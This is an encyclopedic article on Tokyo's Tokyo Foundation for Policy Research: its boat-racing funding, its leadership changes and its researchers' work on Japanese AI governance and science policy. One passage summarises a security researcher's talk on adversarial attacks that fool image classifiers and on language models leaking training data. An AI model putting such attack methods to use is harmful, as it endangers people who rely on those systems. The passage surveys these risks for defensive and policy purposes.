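# The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research and its work on AI governance

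## The organisation: origins, money, leadership and changes of direction

The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research (東京財団政策研究所) is a private, non-profit think tank in Tokyo. Its researchers study Japanese public policy, including taxation, social security, health care, energy and science, and its staff also run scholarship and book-donation programmes in other countries. Some of the researchers have written about the rules governments are making for artificial intelligence, its place in Japan's science and security policy, and its effects on medicine, work, schools and democracy. The organisation was called the Tokyo Foundation from 1999 until February 2018, when it adopted the longer name, and it returned to the shorter one in April 2025.

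### From 1997 to the five research domains

The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research opened on 1 July 1997 as the Global Foundation for Research and Scholarship, with the approval of the Ministry of Transport, which oversaw boat racing. Its money came from the boat-racing industry and from the Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation, a grant-making body now called the Nippon Foundation, according to the Tokyo Foundation's *Organization* page. In an early statement of purpose, the Foundation gave its tasks as policy research, the development of people and the exchange of information. It changed its name to the Tokyo Foundation in May 1999 to give this work a clearer regional character. In April 2010 it became a public interest incorporated foundation, a legal form with tax advantages that requires authorisation from the Cabinet Office.

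When the Tokyo Foundation changed its name again in February 2018, it also became a new kind of organisation. Its 2022 brochure described a complete overhaul, timed for the twentieth anniversary in fiscal 2017, that aimed to match the size and research strength of the world's leading think tanks. Managers had been saving for it. The foundation's *財務報告* (financial report, 2015) shows 200 million yen in reserve for setting up a policy research institute in the fiscal 2014 accounts. Its *Financial Review* shows that the institute fund held 545 million yen by March 2017.

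The new arrangement did not last long. Between August 2020 and March 2021 the Foundation reviewed all its research, and in October 2021 it rebuilt the research division around five domains:

- the economy and public finance, together with environment, resources and energy
- health, medicine, nursing and care
- education, employment and social security
- science, technology and innovation
- the digital revolution and the change it brings to the structure of society

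About thirty research programmes ran at the same time under these headings, each led by a principal investigator, often a university professor whose main job was outside the Foundation. The Tokyo Foundation (2024) later described the redesign, in an English account, as a break with the "convoy system", the postwar practice of moving whole industries forward together at the pace of the weakest. The fifth domain was based on the premise that Japan had come late to the digital revolution and had to change its social structure to catch up. Osamu Sudo's programme on digital transformation, the centre of the Foundation's work on rules for AI, ran under the redesigned system.

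### Boat-racing money and the claim of independence

Boat racing is one of the few forms of gambling that Japanese law permits, and the law directs part of the proceeds to public purposes. Parliament passed the Motorboat Racing Law in 1951, and the first race was held at Omura, near Nagasaki, in April 1952. The Nippon Foundation was later set up under that law to give grants from the proceeds, with Ryoichi Sasakawa as its first chair. Racing still supplies nearly all its income. Its brochure reports 536 million US dollars in revenue from the races and 10 million from donations (Nippon Foundation, 2025). The brochure also includes the Tokyo Foundation in the group of organisations around the Nippon Foundation, along with the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and the Sasakawa Health Foundation.

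Two members of that family, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and the Ship and Ocean Foundation, also contributed at the start, giving 8 billion and 3 billion yen respectively. By March 2017 the Foundation had an endowment of 36.2 billion yen and a net worth of 55.1 billion. Donors had restricted about 52 billion of the net worth to specific purposes, and the largest earmarked fund, at 15.7 billion, was for training future leaders. Net worth had reached 66.9 billion yen by March 2022. The operating budget for fiscal 2022 was 1.99 billion yen, about 3 per cent of that sum, which a reasonably invested endowment can sustain for a long time. The budget was also more than twice the 804 million yen of recurring expenses in fiscal 2016, so the operation grew much larger over the period of the two reorganisations.

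Later figures come from the Tokyo Foundation's *中期経営計画 Vision 2029* (2024), its medium-term management plan for fiscal 2025 to 2029.

| Planned spending (million yen) | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | 527 | 571 |
| of which research projects | 58 | 100 |
| Leadership development | 716 | 799 |
| of which Sylff fellowships | 290 | 340 |
| of which book donations | 302 | 302 |
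| Publicity | 73 | 74 |
| Shared administration | 383 | 431 |
| Total | 1,699 | 1,875 |

A reader who knows the Foundation only as a think tank may find the proportions surprising. Leadership development takes a larger share than policy research, and the Foundation plans to spend three times as much on giving away books in 2029 as on its research projects. (The project line leaves out the running costs of the research division, 329 million yen in fiscal 2025, and a further 140 million for research support.)

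The Ryoichi Sasakawa Young Leaders Fellowship Fund (Sylff) began in 1987, ten years before the Foundation, and has supported more than 17,000 graduate students in the humanities and social sciences at 69 universities in 44 countries. Most of the universities manage their own Sylff endowments, but twenty have returned the money after years of low interest rates, and the Foundation now pays their students directly. Ten of the universities are in China. In fiscal 2021 the Chinese authorities declined to renew the Foundation's permit, so it has had to invite administrators from those universities to Japan for meetings. The book programme, READ JAPAN, has sent about 100,000 English-language books on Japan to more than 1,400 institutions. A smaller fund supports Japanese-language teaching at eight universities in six countries.

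The trustees have formal control. In a Japanese foundation of this type, they appoint the directors and auditors, and the directors choose the president from among themselves. In January 2024 there were five trustees, including Takeju Ogata, president of the Nippon Foundation and a trustee since at least 2015, the economist Hiroshi Yoshikawa, and Reiko Akiike, co-chair in Japan of the Boston Consulting Group. Yohei Sasakawa, the Nippon Foundation's chairman and Ryoichi Sasakawa's son, was honorary chair. None of the seven directors was listed with a Nippon Foundation post. The racing industry had once been represented more directly. According to the Tokyo Foundation's *Boards of Directors and Trustees* (2002), one director headed the national council of race organisers, and one of the two auditors headed the federation of racing associations. The Foundation announced further changes to its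 board in April 2025 and April 2026.

The Tokyo Foundation describes itself as private, non-profit, nonpartisan and intellectually independent. In Vision 2029, its managers write that no particular organisation or ideology influences its work, and that stable funds allow it to take a long view without chasing immediate results.

The argument is fair for the endowment, since a donor cannot easily take back a gift made in 1997 and an institute that lives on capital does not have to please a new client every year. But not all the money comes from the endowment. The managers write that the book programme needs the Nippon Foundation's understanding and cooperation to continue, and under the plan they will apply for new grants along the way. They also plan joint campaigns with the Nippon Foundation and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, whose building has housed the Foundation's office since April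 2025. The Foundation is therefore more independent of government and paying clients than of the Sasakawa group. This probably matters little for its work on AI, because the Nippon Foundation gets its money from boat racing and has no obvious stake in how Japan regulates the technology. A trustee from a consulting firm that sells advice on AI arguably has a more direct stake.

### Kadono, Anzai and Nakabayashi

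Izumi Kadono was president from June 2018 to March 2025, almost exactly the period when the Foundation used its longer name. Kadono was a professor emeritus at Seisen University in Tokyo and had become a trustee of the Foundation by 2015. At that time Kadono also sat on the Cabinet Office commission that vets organisations for public-interest status.

Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist who had also advised the government on AI strategy, led the research side. As executive director and chief executive, he ran the system of five domains. In a July 2022 speech, *A New Vision for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research* (Anzai, 2022), he conceded that Japan already had many think tanks for politics, foreign policy and economics, and asked what this one could add.

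Mieko Nakabayashi, who became president on 1 April 2025, specialises in public finance and American politics. According to the profile published with her *Message from the President*, she worked for ten years on the staff of the United States Senate Budget Committee, returned to Japan in 2002, sat on the finance ministry's Fiscal System Council and was a member of the House of Representatives from 2009 to 2012. She has taught at Waseda University since 2013. She was the Foundation's executive director for policy research immediately before her appointment, according to the Sylff Association's *A New Start for the Tokyo Foundation* (2025). Kadono stayed on as an adviser. The same announcement explains the return to the old name as an attempt to "reembrace our roots" and to clarify the Foundation's mission.

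### Vision 2029 and the ten projects

The plan that Nakabayashi inherited is dated 20 November 2024. In it the managers admit that the Foundation had never planned for the medium or long term, and that the lack of a clear direction had held back its growth. In response, they suspended the whole system of research programmes at the end of March 2025, less than four years after it began. New research would start about six months later, in the autumn. In the meantime, the Foundation would keep publishing existing findings as part of a publicity campaign.

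Japan's falling population replaced the five domains as the single theme. A data unit would forecast the state of the country in 2030 and 2050 and rank the policy problems that emerged. A committee would use the results to choose about ten research projects a year, and the managers did not insist that its members come from outside the foundation. Each area would have a "policy producer", a manager who follows work from the first study to lobbying legislators.

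By fiscal 2029 the Foundation aims to get five or six of its major proposals put into practice, have a network of 100 influential politicians, and help 100 policy secretaries improve their skills. Policy secretaries are aides who help members of the Diet (Japan's parliament) with legislation. These targets are for influence, and none covers the quality of research. The target for proposals is also much harder to measure than the one for politicians, because "put into practice" could mean anything from a clause in a bill to a pilot scheme in one town. The managers promise an outside review halfway through and another evaluation at the end.

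In the plan, digital policy is no longer a separate area. Digital transformation is one of twelve topics under "the transformation of Japanese society", and AI is not among them.

The call for proposals went out in the summer of 2025, on terms listed in Chiba University's *２０２５年度 研究助成 公募情報* (2025), a notice of research grants for its staff. Researchers at universities, companies and non-profit organisations could apply, as could individuals, under two themes: the transformation of Japanese society and a sustainable society. The call omitted the plan's third theme, Japan's place in the world. A project could receive up to 2.5 million yen for the rest of fiscal 2025 and up to 5 million for fiscal 2026, and would end in March 2027. The maximum over eighteen months was therefore 7.5 million yen, or about 50,000 US dollars, roughly what the Foundation can pay in scholarships to the students of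 a single Sylff university in one year. That is enough for surveys, travel and some assistance for professors who draw a salary elsewhere, but not for a research team.

Ten projects began in October 2025. The Tokyo Foundation's *Research Projects* page includes these:

- income tax reform with the help of digital technology, under Motohiro Sato
- the role of local media in a society with a shrinking population, under Keiko Murakami
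- a scheme for measuring the visibility of women and men in Japanese television programmes, on the model of the BBC's 50:50 project, under Miho Konishi
- immigration systems and policies in a time of population decline, under Long Ke
- de-skilling, the loss or waste of workers' skills, and the redesign of policy in response

Takero Doi, a specialist in public finance, leads another. In *Message from the President for 2026*, Nakabayashi (2026) listed the ten projects' fields as fiscal policy and social security, healthcare and welfare, labour and immigration, education, media, and the revival of local communities. Neither AI nor digital policy is among them, and the project closest to either, Sato's, is about income tax. A project on schools or hospitals may well touch on AI, but AI is no longer a research field of its own at the Foundation.

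The new president has not made it one in public either. In May 2026 Naoyuki Haraoka interviewed Nakabayashi for *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, the magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation, largely about what think tanks are for. She wants them to push a government too busy with daily crises towards structural reform, voice well-founded minority opinions, and give scholars a place to become "public intellectuals" who can explain their work to people with no time for jargon. Her example of such explanation was a proposal on the circular economy, the reuse of materials a country already has, which the staff retitled "A Treasure Trove Worth 13 Trillion Yen". One of the foundation's four policy producers, a former chief producer of television news, turns policy into short videos. Nakabayashi also described National Vision 2050, a project in which politicians and civil servants discuss the country's long-term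 future. She said that "only a private think tank is capable of conducting such experiments" and that she hopes to publish the project as a book.

Haraoka mentioned AI once, as an example of a technology whose effects are too wide for narrow specialists to deal with alone. Nakabayashi agreed with the point about specialists but did not return to AI. She talked instead about Japanese students who avoid politics, Americans who have grown afraid to discuss it, and the spread of extreme views on social media.

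Since the change of president, headlines on the Tokyo Foundation's *News* pages have recorded exchanges with the Brookings Institution, the Heritage Foundation and the Social Science Research Council from the United States, the SIGNAL Group from Israel and the Institute for Security Studies from South Africa. They also record a seminar on the International Monetary Fund's economic outlook and a conference on democracy in Uzbekistan. None of these headlines mentions AI.

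## Osamu Sudo's programme and the rules for AI

### Japan's rules up to 2026

Japan governs AI mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that carry no legal penalties. The approach dates from April 2016, when Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and later prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI research and development to the other G7 members. Japan chaired the G7 that year. *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) lists the principles as transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew on them for the AI principles it adopted in 2019.

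In Japan, the communications ministry issued draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, adding a ninth principle on collaboration between AI systems. In March 2019 the Cabinet Office issued the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which apply across the government and cover areas such as human rights, education, privacy and fair competition. The communications ministry added guidelines for those who use AI in August 2019, and the economy ministry later wrote a third set. In April 2024 the two ministries merged all three sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which they had revised twice by March 2025. Companies now consult this merged text, which is based on the 2019 principles.

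The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit of May 2023, again under Japan's presidency. By December the members had agreed on guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. A public reporting framework has operated since February 2025. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026) explain in *透明性を起点とした AI の適正性確保に向けた提言* that a company answers 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk management, incidents and spending on safety research, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

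By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports, and more of them came from Japan than from anywhere else. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also took part. Companies decide for themselves how much to write and may answer that a question does not apply to them. At a November 2025 meeting, described in *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* from the University of Tokyo's Tokyo College, the representative of the telecoms company KDDI recommended drafting the answers with ChatGPT, since most of the work is rearranging information the company has already published. NTT's representative reported more enquiries from institutional investors. Joining the framework evidently takes little effort and brings some commercial benefit, which helps explain why organisations take part, but neither remark is evidence that a company has changed how it builds AI. Kudo and colleagues want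 a regulator or outside body to check whether companies do what they promise in their reports.

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law specifically on AI. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, the prime minister heads a strategic headquarters of all cabinet ministers, and the government draws up a basic plan for AI, writes guidelines in line with international norms, and studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. The government can advise companies, and they must cooperate with its measures, but the law sets no penalty for refusing. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the duty to cooperate as legally non-binding. Penalties under other laws, such as personal data and copyright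 laws, still apply.

The law addresses Japan's low private investment in AI much more directly than public demand for regulation, though the government cited both in its case for the bill. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* quotes a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, more than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13 per cent thought that existing rules made AI safe to use. The summary also puts Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI in 2023, at about 700 million US dollars, and reports that 9 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI.

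The direction had not changed by the first half of 2026. In January, Kudo and colleagues started from the Act and asked the government to use its investigative powers to look for gaps in existing law. In May, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), from a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, called for shifting the focus from how strict regulation is to "the design of trust".

Yoshinaga gives several reasons for preferring soft law: Japan needs AI to make up for a shortage of workers, legislation moves more slowly than the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines anyway, because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support and possible legislation. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines and so feel bound by them. (A company that helps to write a guideline can also keep it mild.)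 Yoshinaga accepts that the model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

According to CSIS, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 differs from Japan's approach mainly in what triggers enforcement. A European regulator can act when the provider of a high-risk system has skipped a required process, such as risk management or technical documentation. In Japan those processes are only recommended, and the authorities step in under existing law when harm has occurred.

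### Sudo's posts and the texts that came from them

Osamu Sudo, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo who has taught at Chuo University since April 2020, helped make these rules. He became chair of the Cabinet Office's council on human-centred AI principles in May 2018 and took up his post at the Foundation on 1 October 2021, according to Sudo (2022), *CPS/DXの展開とELSIの在り方*. He also chaired the AI Network Society council, which the communications ministry set up in October 2016. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a report from JIPDEC, a Japanese body that promotes the use of information, lists the council as running from 2016 to 2022, but Sudo still listed both chairmanships as current in March 2025. He sat on an OECD group of AI experts in 2018 and 2019 and on the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2020.

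| Date | Text | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines | AI Network Society council |
| March 2019 | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Cabinet Office council |
| August 2019 | AI Utilisation Guidelines | AI Network Society council |
| July 2022 | Sudo's talk on digital transformation policy | The Foundation |
| February 2024 | Talks by Sudo, Mitsunaga and colleagues | The Foundation |
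| March 2025 | Sudo's talk on advanced AI | The Foundation |

The council texts were complete more than two years before Sudo joined the Foundation, so the Foundation cannot take credit for them. The 2016 principles predate both councils. In July 2022, however, Sudo used a slide from the AI Network Society council to explain the EU's draft law to the Foundation's audience, and summarised lectures that two foreign economists had given at a forum organised by the ministry.

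Sudo had directed Chuo University's centre for the ethical, legal and social issues of technology since April 2021, and he announced in the same talk that the centre and the Foundation's team would work together on new forms of governance. The centre also offers companies advice on their individual problems.

### The programme and its change of subject

Sudo's research programme at the Foundation studied the social impact of digital transformation in Japan. He set out its first aims in *これからのデジタルトランスフォーメーション政策と空間変容*, the slides for the July 2022 talk. Japan, he argued, had fallen behind other countries, particularly in investment in cloud computing. The team would run trials on three practical matters:

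- common standards for data
- the design of cloud systems
- open interfaces, the published connection points through which one organisation's software can use another's data, with systems linked loosely enough that each can change without breaking the rest

It would then cover security, personal data, virtual worlds and the decentralised web, and propose a form of "agile" digital governance, in which rule-makers continually revise the rules as the technology changes. The AI Guidelines for Business later took the same approach.

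A year later, the programme had shifted its focus to AI. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and a programme on digital technology could hardly have ignored it. In its research brochure of July 2023, the Foundation called AI the future core of digital transformation and said Japan lagged far behind the United States, China and Britain in generative AI. The team now planned to compare national strategies, run trials and surveys, and propose a new AI strategy for Japan. It kept cloud systems, open interfaces, security and personal data as topics, but dropped data standards, virtual worlds, the decentralised web and agile governance. Agile governance had been the only original aim that dealt directly with how to make rules, so the programme's stated interest in regulation shrank as it turned towards AI.

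The team presented its work for fiscal 2023 at a webinar in February 2024. In *日本におけるDXの社会的インパクトに関する研究*, Sudo introduced talks on subjects including a statistical analysis of digital transformation, trials of generative AI and cloud services in local communities, ethical and legal issues of generative AI, and a survey of attitudes to privacy when cameras identify people at a distance. Sudo's own contribution, *DXを高度化する生成・マルチモーダルAIと人間の社会的行為*, opened with AI-generated portraits of himself in the styles of Yokoyama Taikan and Modigliani.

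The programme seems to have ended the following month, about a year before the general suspension of March 2025. The Tokyo Foundation's *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Japanese Social Structure* gives the programme's last year as 2024, and the fiscal 2024 brochure omits it from the list of current research.

### The July 2022 question about European law

Most of the July 2022 talk covered new technology, from quantum computers to concerts inside video games. Sudo then turned to governance and asked whether the European Commission's proposed AI law could coexist with Web3. The law, proposed in April 2021, would sort AI systems into four levels of risk according to their purpose and use, and set rules for each level. Web3 is a proposed version of the web built on blockchains (shared records that no single party controls), in which users would hold their own data and deal with each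 other without a central platform.

He gave no answer in the slides, which move on to his work for an international expert group. He was presumably concerned about responsibility. A European-style law places duties on whoever provides or operates a system, and a service that runs on thousands of independent machines may have no such person. That is a problem for any regulator, but hardly an objection to binding law in particular, since a guideline also needs somebody to follow it.

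Sudo also quoted Philip Rosedale, the founder of the company behind the virtual world Second Life, on the prospect of a virtual world funded by targeted advertising, as Facebook is. Rosedale said the operator would watch every movement of each user's avatar and adjust what people saw, and he thought society should not permit such a world. This is the closest the talk comes to calling for a ban. The March 2025 slides do not revisit Rosedale's warning or the question about Europe.

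### Mitsunaga on errors, attacks and leaks

Takuho Mitsunaga, a security researcher on Sudo's team, gave the programme's most concrete account of what can go wrong with AI in a February 2024 talk, *DX実現に向けた安全安心なAI利用について*. Mitsunaga began with the benefits, citing a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers in which generative AI raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 35 per cent among new or weaker staff, and then described three kinds of risk.

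Biased errors come from the data. A system that learns from past human decisions also learns the prejudices in them, as Amazon found when its recruitment software marked women down. American police arrested a Black man by mistake after a face recognition system misidentified him. When Mitsunaga asked an image generator for bank employees at a party in swimwear, it drew the women in swimsuits and the men in business suits. The proposed remedy was for people to keep checking both the data and the results, but Mitsunaga acknowledged that the people who check have biases too, often without knowing it.

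Deliberate attacks exploit the difference between human and machine vision. In a well-known experiment, researchers added noise to a photograph of a panda that was too faint for people to notice, but it made a system classify the animal as a gibbon. Others altered a stop sign so that a system read it as a 45 mph speed limit, or projected a human figure onto a road to deceive a Tesla. Developers can train a system on such altered images to make it more robust, and attackers then look for new ones. Mitsunaga had worked on such attacks in a paper with Satoshi Okada on stickers that fool a camera.

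Leaks occur because a language model can reproduce parts of its training data when a user asks the right question. Some of that data may have been public when the developer collected it but become private later, and some may never have been public.

On governance, Mitsunaga cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (which the Trump administration has since revoked), the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that 28 countries signed that November, and the Cabinet Office's human-centred principles, from the council that Sudo chaired. The slides do not mention the EU's law or the Hiroshima AI Process, whose framework the G7 had adopted two months earlier. Mitsunaga concluded that people must decide which tasks to leave to AI and which to supervise closely, and that many interested parties should share in governing it. Mitsunaga's example was Allied Irish Banks, which had tested its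 algorithms for fairness with the consultancy Accenture and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. This is a rather weak model of shared governance, because it includes a company, its consultant and a research institute but none of the customers whom the algorithms assess.

### Sudo's talk of March 2025

Sudo spoke again on 21 March 2025, for Lui Yoshida's project on training teachers. By then generative models were the main subject. Sudo (2025), in *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成*, named four elements as the core of responsible AI: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. The list differs little from the principles of 2016 and 2019. He added that researchers should work out what they can measure in the most advanced systems and build better tools for measuring it, so that people can govern AI better. He thought this most urgent in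 health care, education, finance and the environment.

Sudo's second proposal was for universities to serve as an *agora*, the public meeting place of a Greek city, where representatives of business, civil society, government, the law, education, the sciences, the humanities and working people would debate how to use advanced AI. This would involve a much wider range of people than Mitsunaga's bank. Sudo did not explain who would choose the representatives or what would happen to their conclusions.

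Sudo considered whether AI could help such a debate, drawing on an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They had 439 people in Britain discuss public policy in 75 small groups. In each group, a human mediator and a language model, which the researchers called the Habermas Machine, each wrote a statement meant to express the group's common view. Participants preferred the model's version 56 per cent of the time. Sudo asked whether the statements reflected every opinion equally, and concluded that AI could at present act as a mediator but could not chair a meeting, because a chair has to persuade people. He left it to universities to study whether AI should ever chair one.

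Sudo ended with three subjects for research: how far language models understand what they write, how to align AI's moral reasoning with people's, and what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He did not predict when AGI would arrive or what would result. He asked for steady work on several scenarios at once, and named the OECD, the European AI Office and the Global Partnership on AI as bodies already doing this.

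### How far the talks argue for soft law

A case for soft law has to show that guidance changes what companies do, or that penalties would do more harm than good. Yoshinaga argues both points. Sudo and Mitsunaga's slides contain neither argument, though both may have said more when presenting them. Both seem sympathetic to soft law, given the early interest in agile governance, the doubt about the European draft, the trust in discussion and Mitsunaga's use of the Cabinet Office principles.

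Yet nearly everything they recommend would fit just as well into a binding law. Human supervision is the clearest example. CSIS points out that the EU requires it for high-risk AI and Japan has no such special rule, so a listener convinced by Mitsunaga might reasonably conclude that Japan should adopt one. Better measurement would be at least as useful to a regulator that can impose fines as to a company writing a voluntary report. The open debate Sudo wants could also lead to a demand for legislation, since many people in Japan told KPMG that AI needs regulation. Sudo's contribution to soft law is in the texts of the government councils, and the Foundation's talks add little to the argument for soft law.

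A brief search found no Foundation paper on the AI Promotion Act. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives addressed the Hiroshima AI Process in *AI の責任ある展開に向けて* (2023), which asked the G7 to support a continuing forum for debate among many interests, make countries' rules work together without making them identical, and clarify who is responsible at each stage from development to use. It called for new legislation where existing law is unclear or vulnerable people need protection. Hideaki Shiroyama, who led the Foundation's programme on science and technology policy, commented on the paper as a professor at the university.

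## Science policy, economic security and Japan's AI strategy

### Anzai's address of July 2022

While Sudo and Mitsunaga asked how people should control AI, Yuichiro Anzai, the Foundation's chief executive from December 2020, was more worried about whether Japan could build and use it. In 1976 he had gone to Carnegie Mellon University as a postdoctoral researcher under Herbert Simon, whose attempt to model decisions mathematically had led him into artificial intelligence. Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978 for work on how organisations make decisions. Anzai later became president of Keio University and of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. In April 2016 Shinzo Abe's government set up an Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, which Anzai chaired. He had therefore helped to make the AI strategy that he criticised in July 2022.

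Anzai began by explaining why a government should care about AI. A market research firm had valued the world AI market at 40 to 50 trillion yen, and control of data was becoming a source of political as well as economic power. AI also mattered in war. AI-equipped drones, reportedly Turkish, had played a key part in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh.

Military use made the supply of chips a matter of national security. Japan's production of logic chips, which carry out calculations, was in a state of collapse, and Taiwan made about half of the world's chips. Japan's computing capacity was also limited. The economy ministry had one world-class supercomputer dedicated to AI, and Anzai wanted the government to equip several sites.

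Anzai also said that the education ministry, which handles about half of the government's science budget and pays for most basic research, had avoided any direct involvement with defence. Many academics, especially at the national universities, preferred it that way. He argued that science policy could no longer stay separate from security, since both depended on the same technologies, but he did not say how much defence work universities should accept. He thought that few people knew about the issue, and that think tanks should give the public unbiased information.

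He thought Japan's worst shortage was of trained people, including users of AI as well as researchers and developers. Its computer science graduates mostly joined the companies that make and sell IT systems, and very few joined the companies and government offices that buy them. A buyer without experts tends to leave everything to the supplier, although an AI project needs the two to consult continually. This is the most useful point in the address, because a government with enough money can buy computers fairly quickly, but training people takes much longer.

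### Chips, computers and people in 2026

Of Anzai's complaints, the one about computers is the most outdated. In its May 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party lists "large-scale securing of compute resources" among the achievements of the previous three years. As the governing party, it is not a neutral judge of that record, and it still wants the government to treat computing and electricity as national infrastructure.

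Dependence on foreign chips remains a worry, but Anzai exaggerated when he asked whether Japan could safely be "totally dependent on other countries". The party's subcommittee points out that Japan is an indispensable supplier of chip-making equipment and wafers. It rejects complete self-sufficiency as unrealistic and asks for control in the most important areas, such as defence and critical infrastructure. The government has meanwhile returned to subsidising the chip industry. *経済安全保障と日本における産業政策の復活* (Armstrong and Urata, 2026) describes this as a revival of Japan's postwar industrial policy for different reasons: the old policy aimed at catching up and exporting, while the new one responds to fragile supply chains and US-China rivalry.

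The shortage of people persists. According to the white paper, Japan is still far behind the other major countries in the depth of its talent and in the share of companies that use AI. The share of companies using AI is a rough measure of the problem Anzai identified on the user's side.

### The March 2024 study and the ministries

Hideaki Shiroyama's programme, which began in October 2021, studied how the government might organise itself to supply what Anzai said Japan lacked. Shiroyama, Kishimoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) published the results as *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築* ("Rebuilding the science and technology policy system to address social problems"). They started from the idea that a government cannot deal with climate change or an ageing population just by paying for new technology. Regulators, other ministries, companies and local governments also have to change what they do,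 and somebody has to coordinate them.

The Foundation had already taken up this problem when *科学技術政策の司令塔として総合科学技術会議の抜本改革を* (Tokyo Foundation, 2010) called for an overhaul of the government's science council, which could not direct spending properly because its relationship with the education ministry was unclear. In 2014 the government added "innovation" to the council's name. In 2024 Shiroyama found that the problem remained in a new form. The Cabinet Office now has its own budget for two large programmes, the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP), which began in 2014, and the Moonshot programme of long-term, high-risk research, which began in 2020. Both are separate from the ministries' own research programmes, so officials have to link them to the ministries and to each other.

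The European Union puts its own officials in charge of comparable "missions", usually senior people from the department responsible for the subject, such as energy or health. Japan brings in programme directors from industry and universities. These directors may know the technology better, but they presumably find it harder to get a ministry to act.

The five chapters cover a wide range of cases.

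| Author | Cases | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Hideaki Shiroyama | EU missions, SIP, Moonshot | Choose goals more openly; give ministries a clear share of responsibility; train coordinators |
| Atsuo Kishimoto | Review of regulations in Japan, Britain and Canada | Assess how rules affect innovation; create a single contact point for new technologies |
| Kazuto Suzuki | Defence research, chips, export controls, takeovers | Train specialists in both technology and security; coordinate ministries; improve intelligence |
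| Akio Kurokawa | AI medical devices, regenerative medicine, drug prices | Bring companies into rule-making openly; build up expertise in ministries |
| Makiko Matsuo | Types of mission and how to run them | Start broad missions only when the benefit justifies the cost of coordination |

### How driverless cars brought the ministries together

Automated driving is the study's clearest example of coordination that worked. The first round of SIP funded technology such as detailed digital maps, with a main aim of reducing road accidents. From 2014, the government's IT headquarters also worked with industry on a roadmap for intelligent transport, which it revised repeatedly. Shiroyama considers the roadmap important to the programme's success because it connected the research with other work, including the police's changes to traffic rules. Kishimoto explains that a company cannot run a business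 with driverless cars until the law allows them, so in this case new regulation makes the product possible.

The roadmap also changed the purpose of the research. In 2014 the aim was to have the safest road traffic in the world. By 2020 officials had added the aims of ensuring freedom of movement, reviving local communities and easing the shortage of workers. The second round of SIP addressed the shortage of drivers, and the third, from 2023, broadened from driverless cars to new forms of transport.

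All this is evidence that officials worked together. Shiroyama gives no figures for accidents or for driverless services in operation, so a reader cannot tell how much the public gained from their cooperation.

*社会課題解決・科学技術ガバナンスにおけるStrategic Intelligence（戦略的知性）のエコシステム形成における「つなぐ」能力の必要性* (Matsuo, 2025) discusses biomanufacturing, the use of living cells to make materials that now come from oil. University research does not lead smoothly into factory production, and raw materials are short. Even a good technology would need safety rules, data-sharing agreements, investors and a price that customers will pay, and nobody has joined these stages into one process.

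### Suzuki on defence research and rivalry with China

Kazuto Suzuki, who like Shiroyama is a professor at the University of Tokyo, served on the United Nations panel of experts on sanctions against Iran from 2013 to 2015, according to a profile by the science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (2023). Suzuki's chapter discusses the separation of research from defence that Anzai had raised. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, resolved in 1950 and again in 1967 that they would do no research for the purpose of war. Since almost any technology can have a military use, researchers came to judge a project by who paid for it, and refused money from the defence ministry. After the ministry began offering grants for civilian research, the Council upheld its earlier resolutions in 2017 but left the decision to each university.

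Suzuki objects that this test is based only on where the money comes from, not on how people will use the results. The test has also become easy to get round, because the Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 lets the government pay for security-related research through other ministries, and a researcher who would refuse a defence grant may accept a grant from one of them. This eases the practical problem Anzai described but not the moral one, and Suzuki wants scientists to face the conflict between research ethics and national security directly.

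The Act is also meant to make supply chains more resilient. Its central aim is "strategic autonomy", which means not relying so heavily on one country that it can apply pressure by cutting off supplies. Suzuki considers this insufficient because it does not deter the other country. He argues that Japan also needs "strategic indispensability", or products that others cannot get elsewhere, so that anyone who puts pressure on Japan risks retaliation. His example is JSR, which has nearly 30 per cent of the world market for photoresist, a light-sensitive material essential for making chips. A government-backed fund moved to buy the company, and Suzuki interprets this as a decision to keep its technology out of foreign hands. For the same reason, he is wary of cutting economic ties with China. In an article that Koiwai quotes, he recommends selling China products it will come to depend on while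 giving away as little of the technology as possible.

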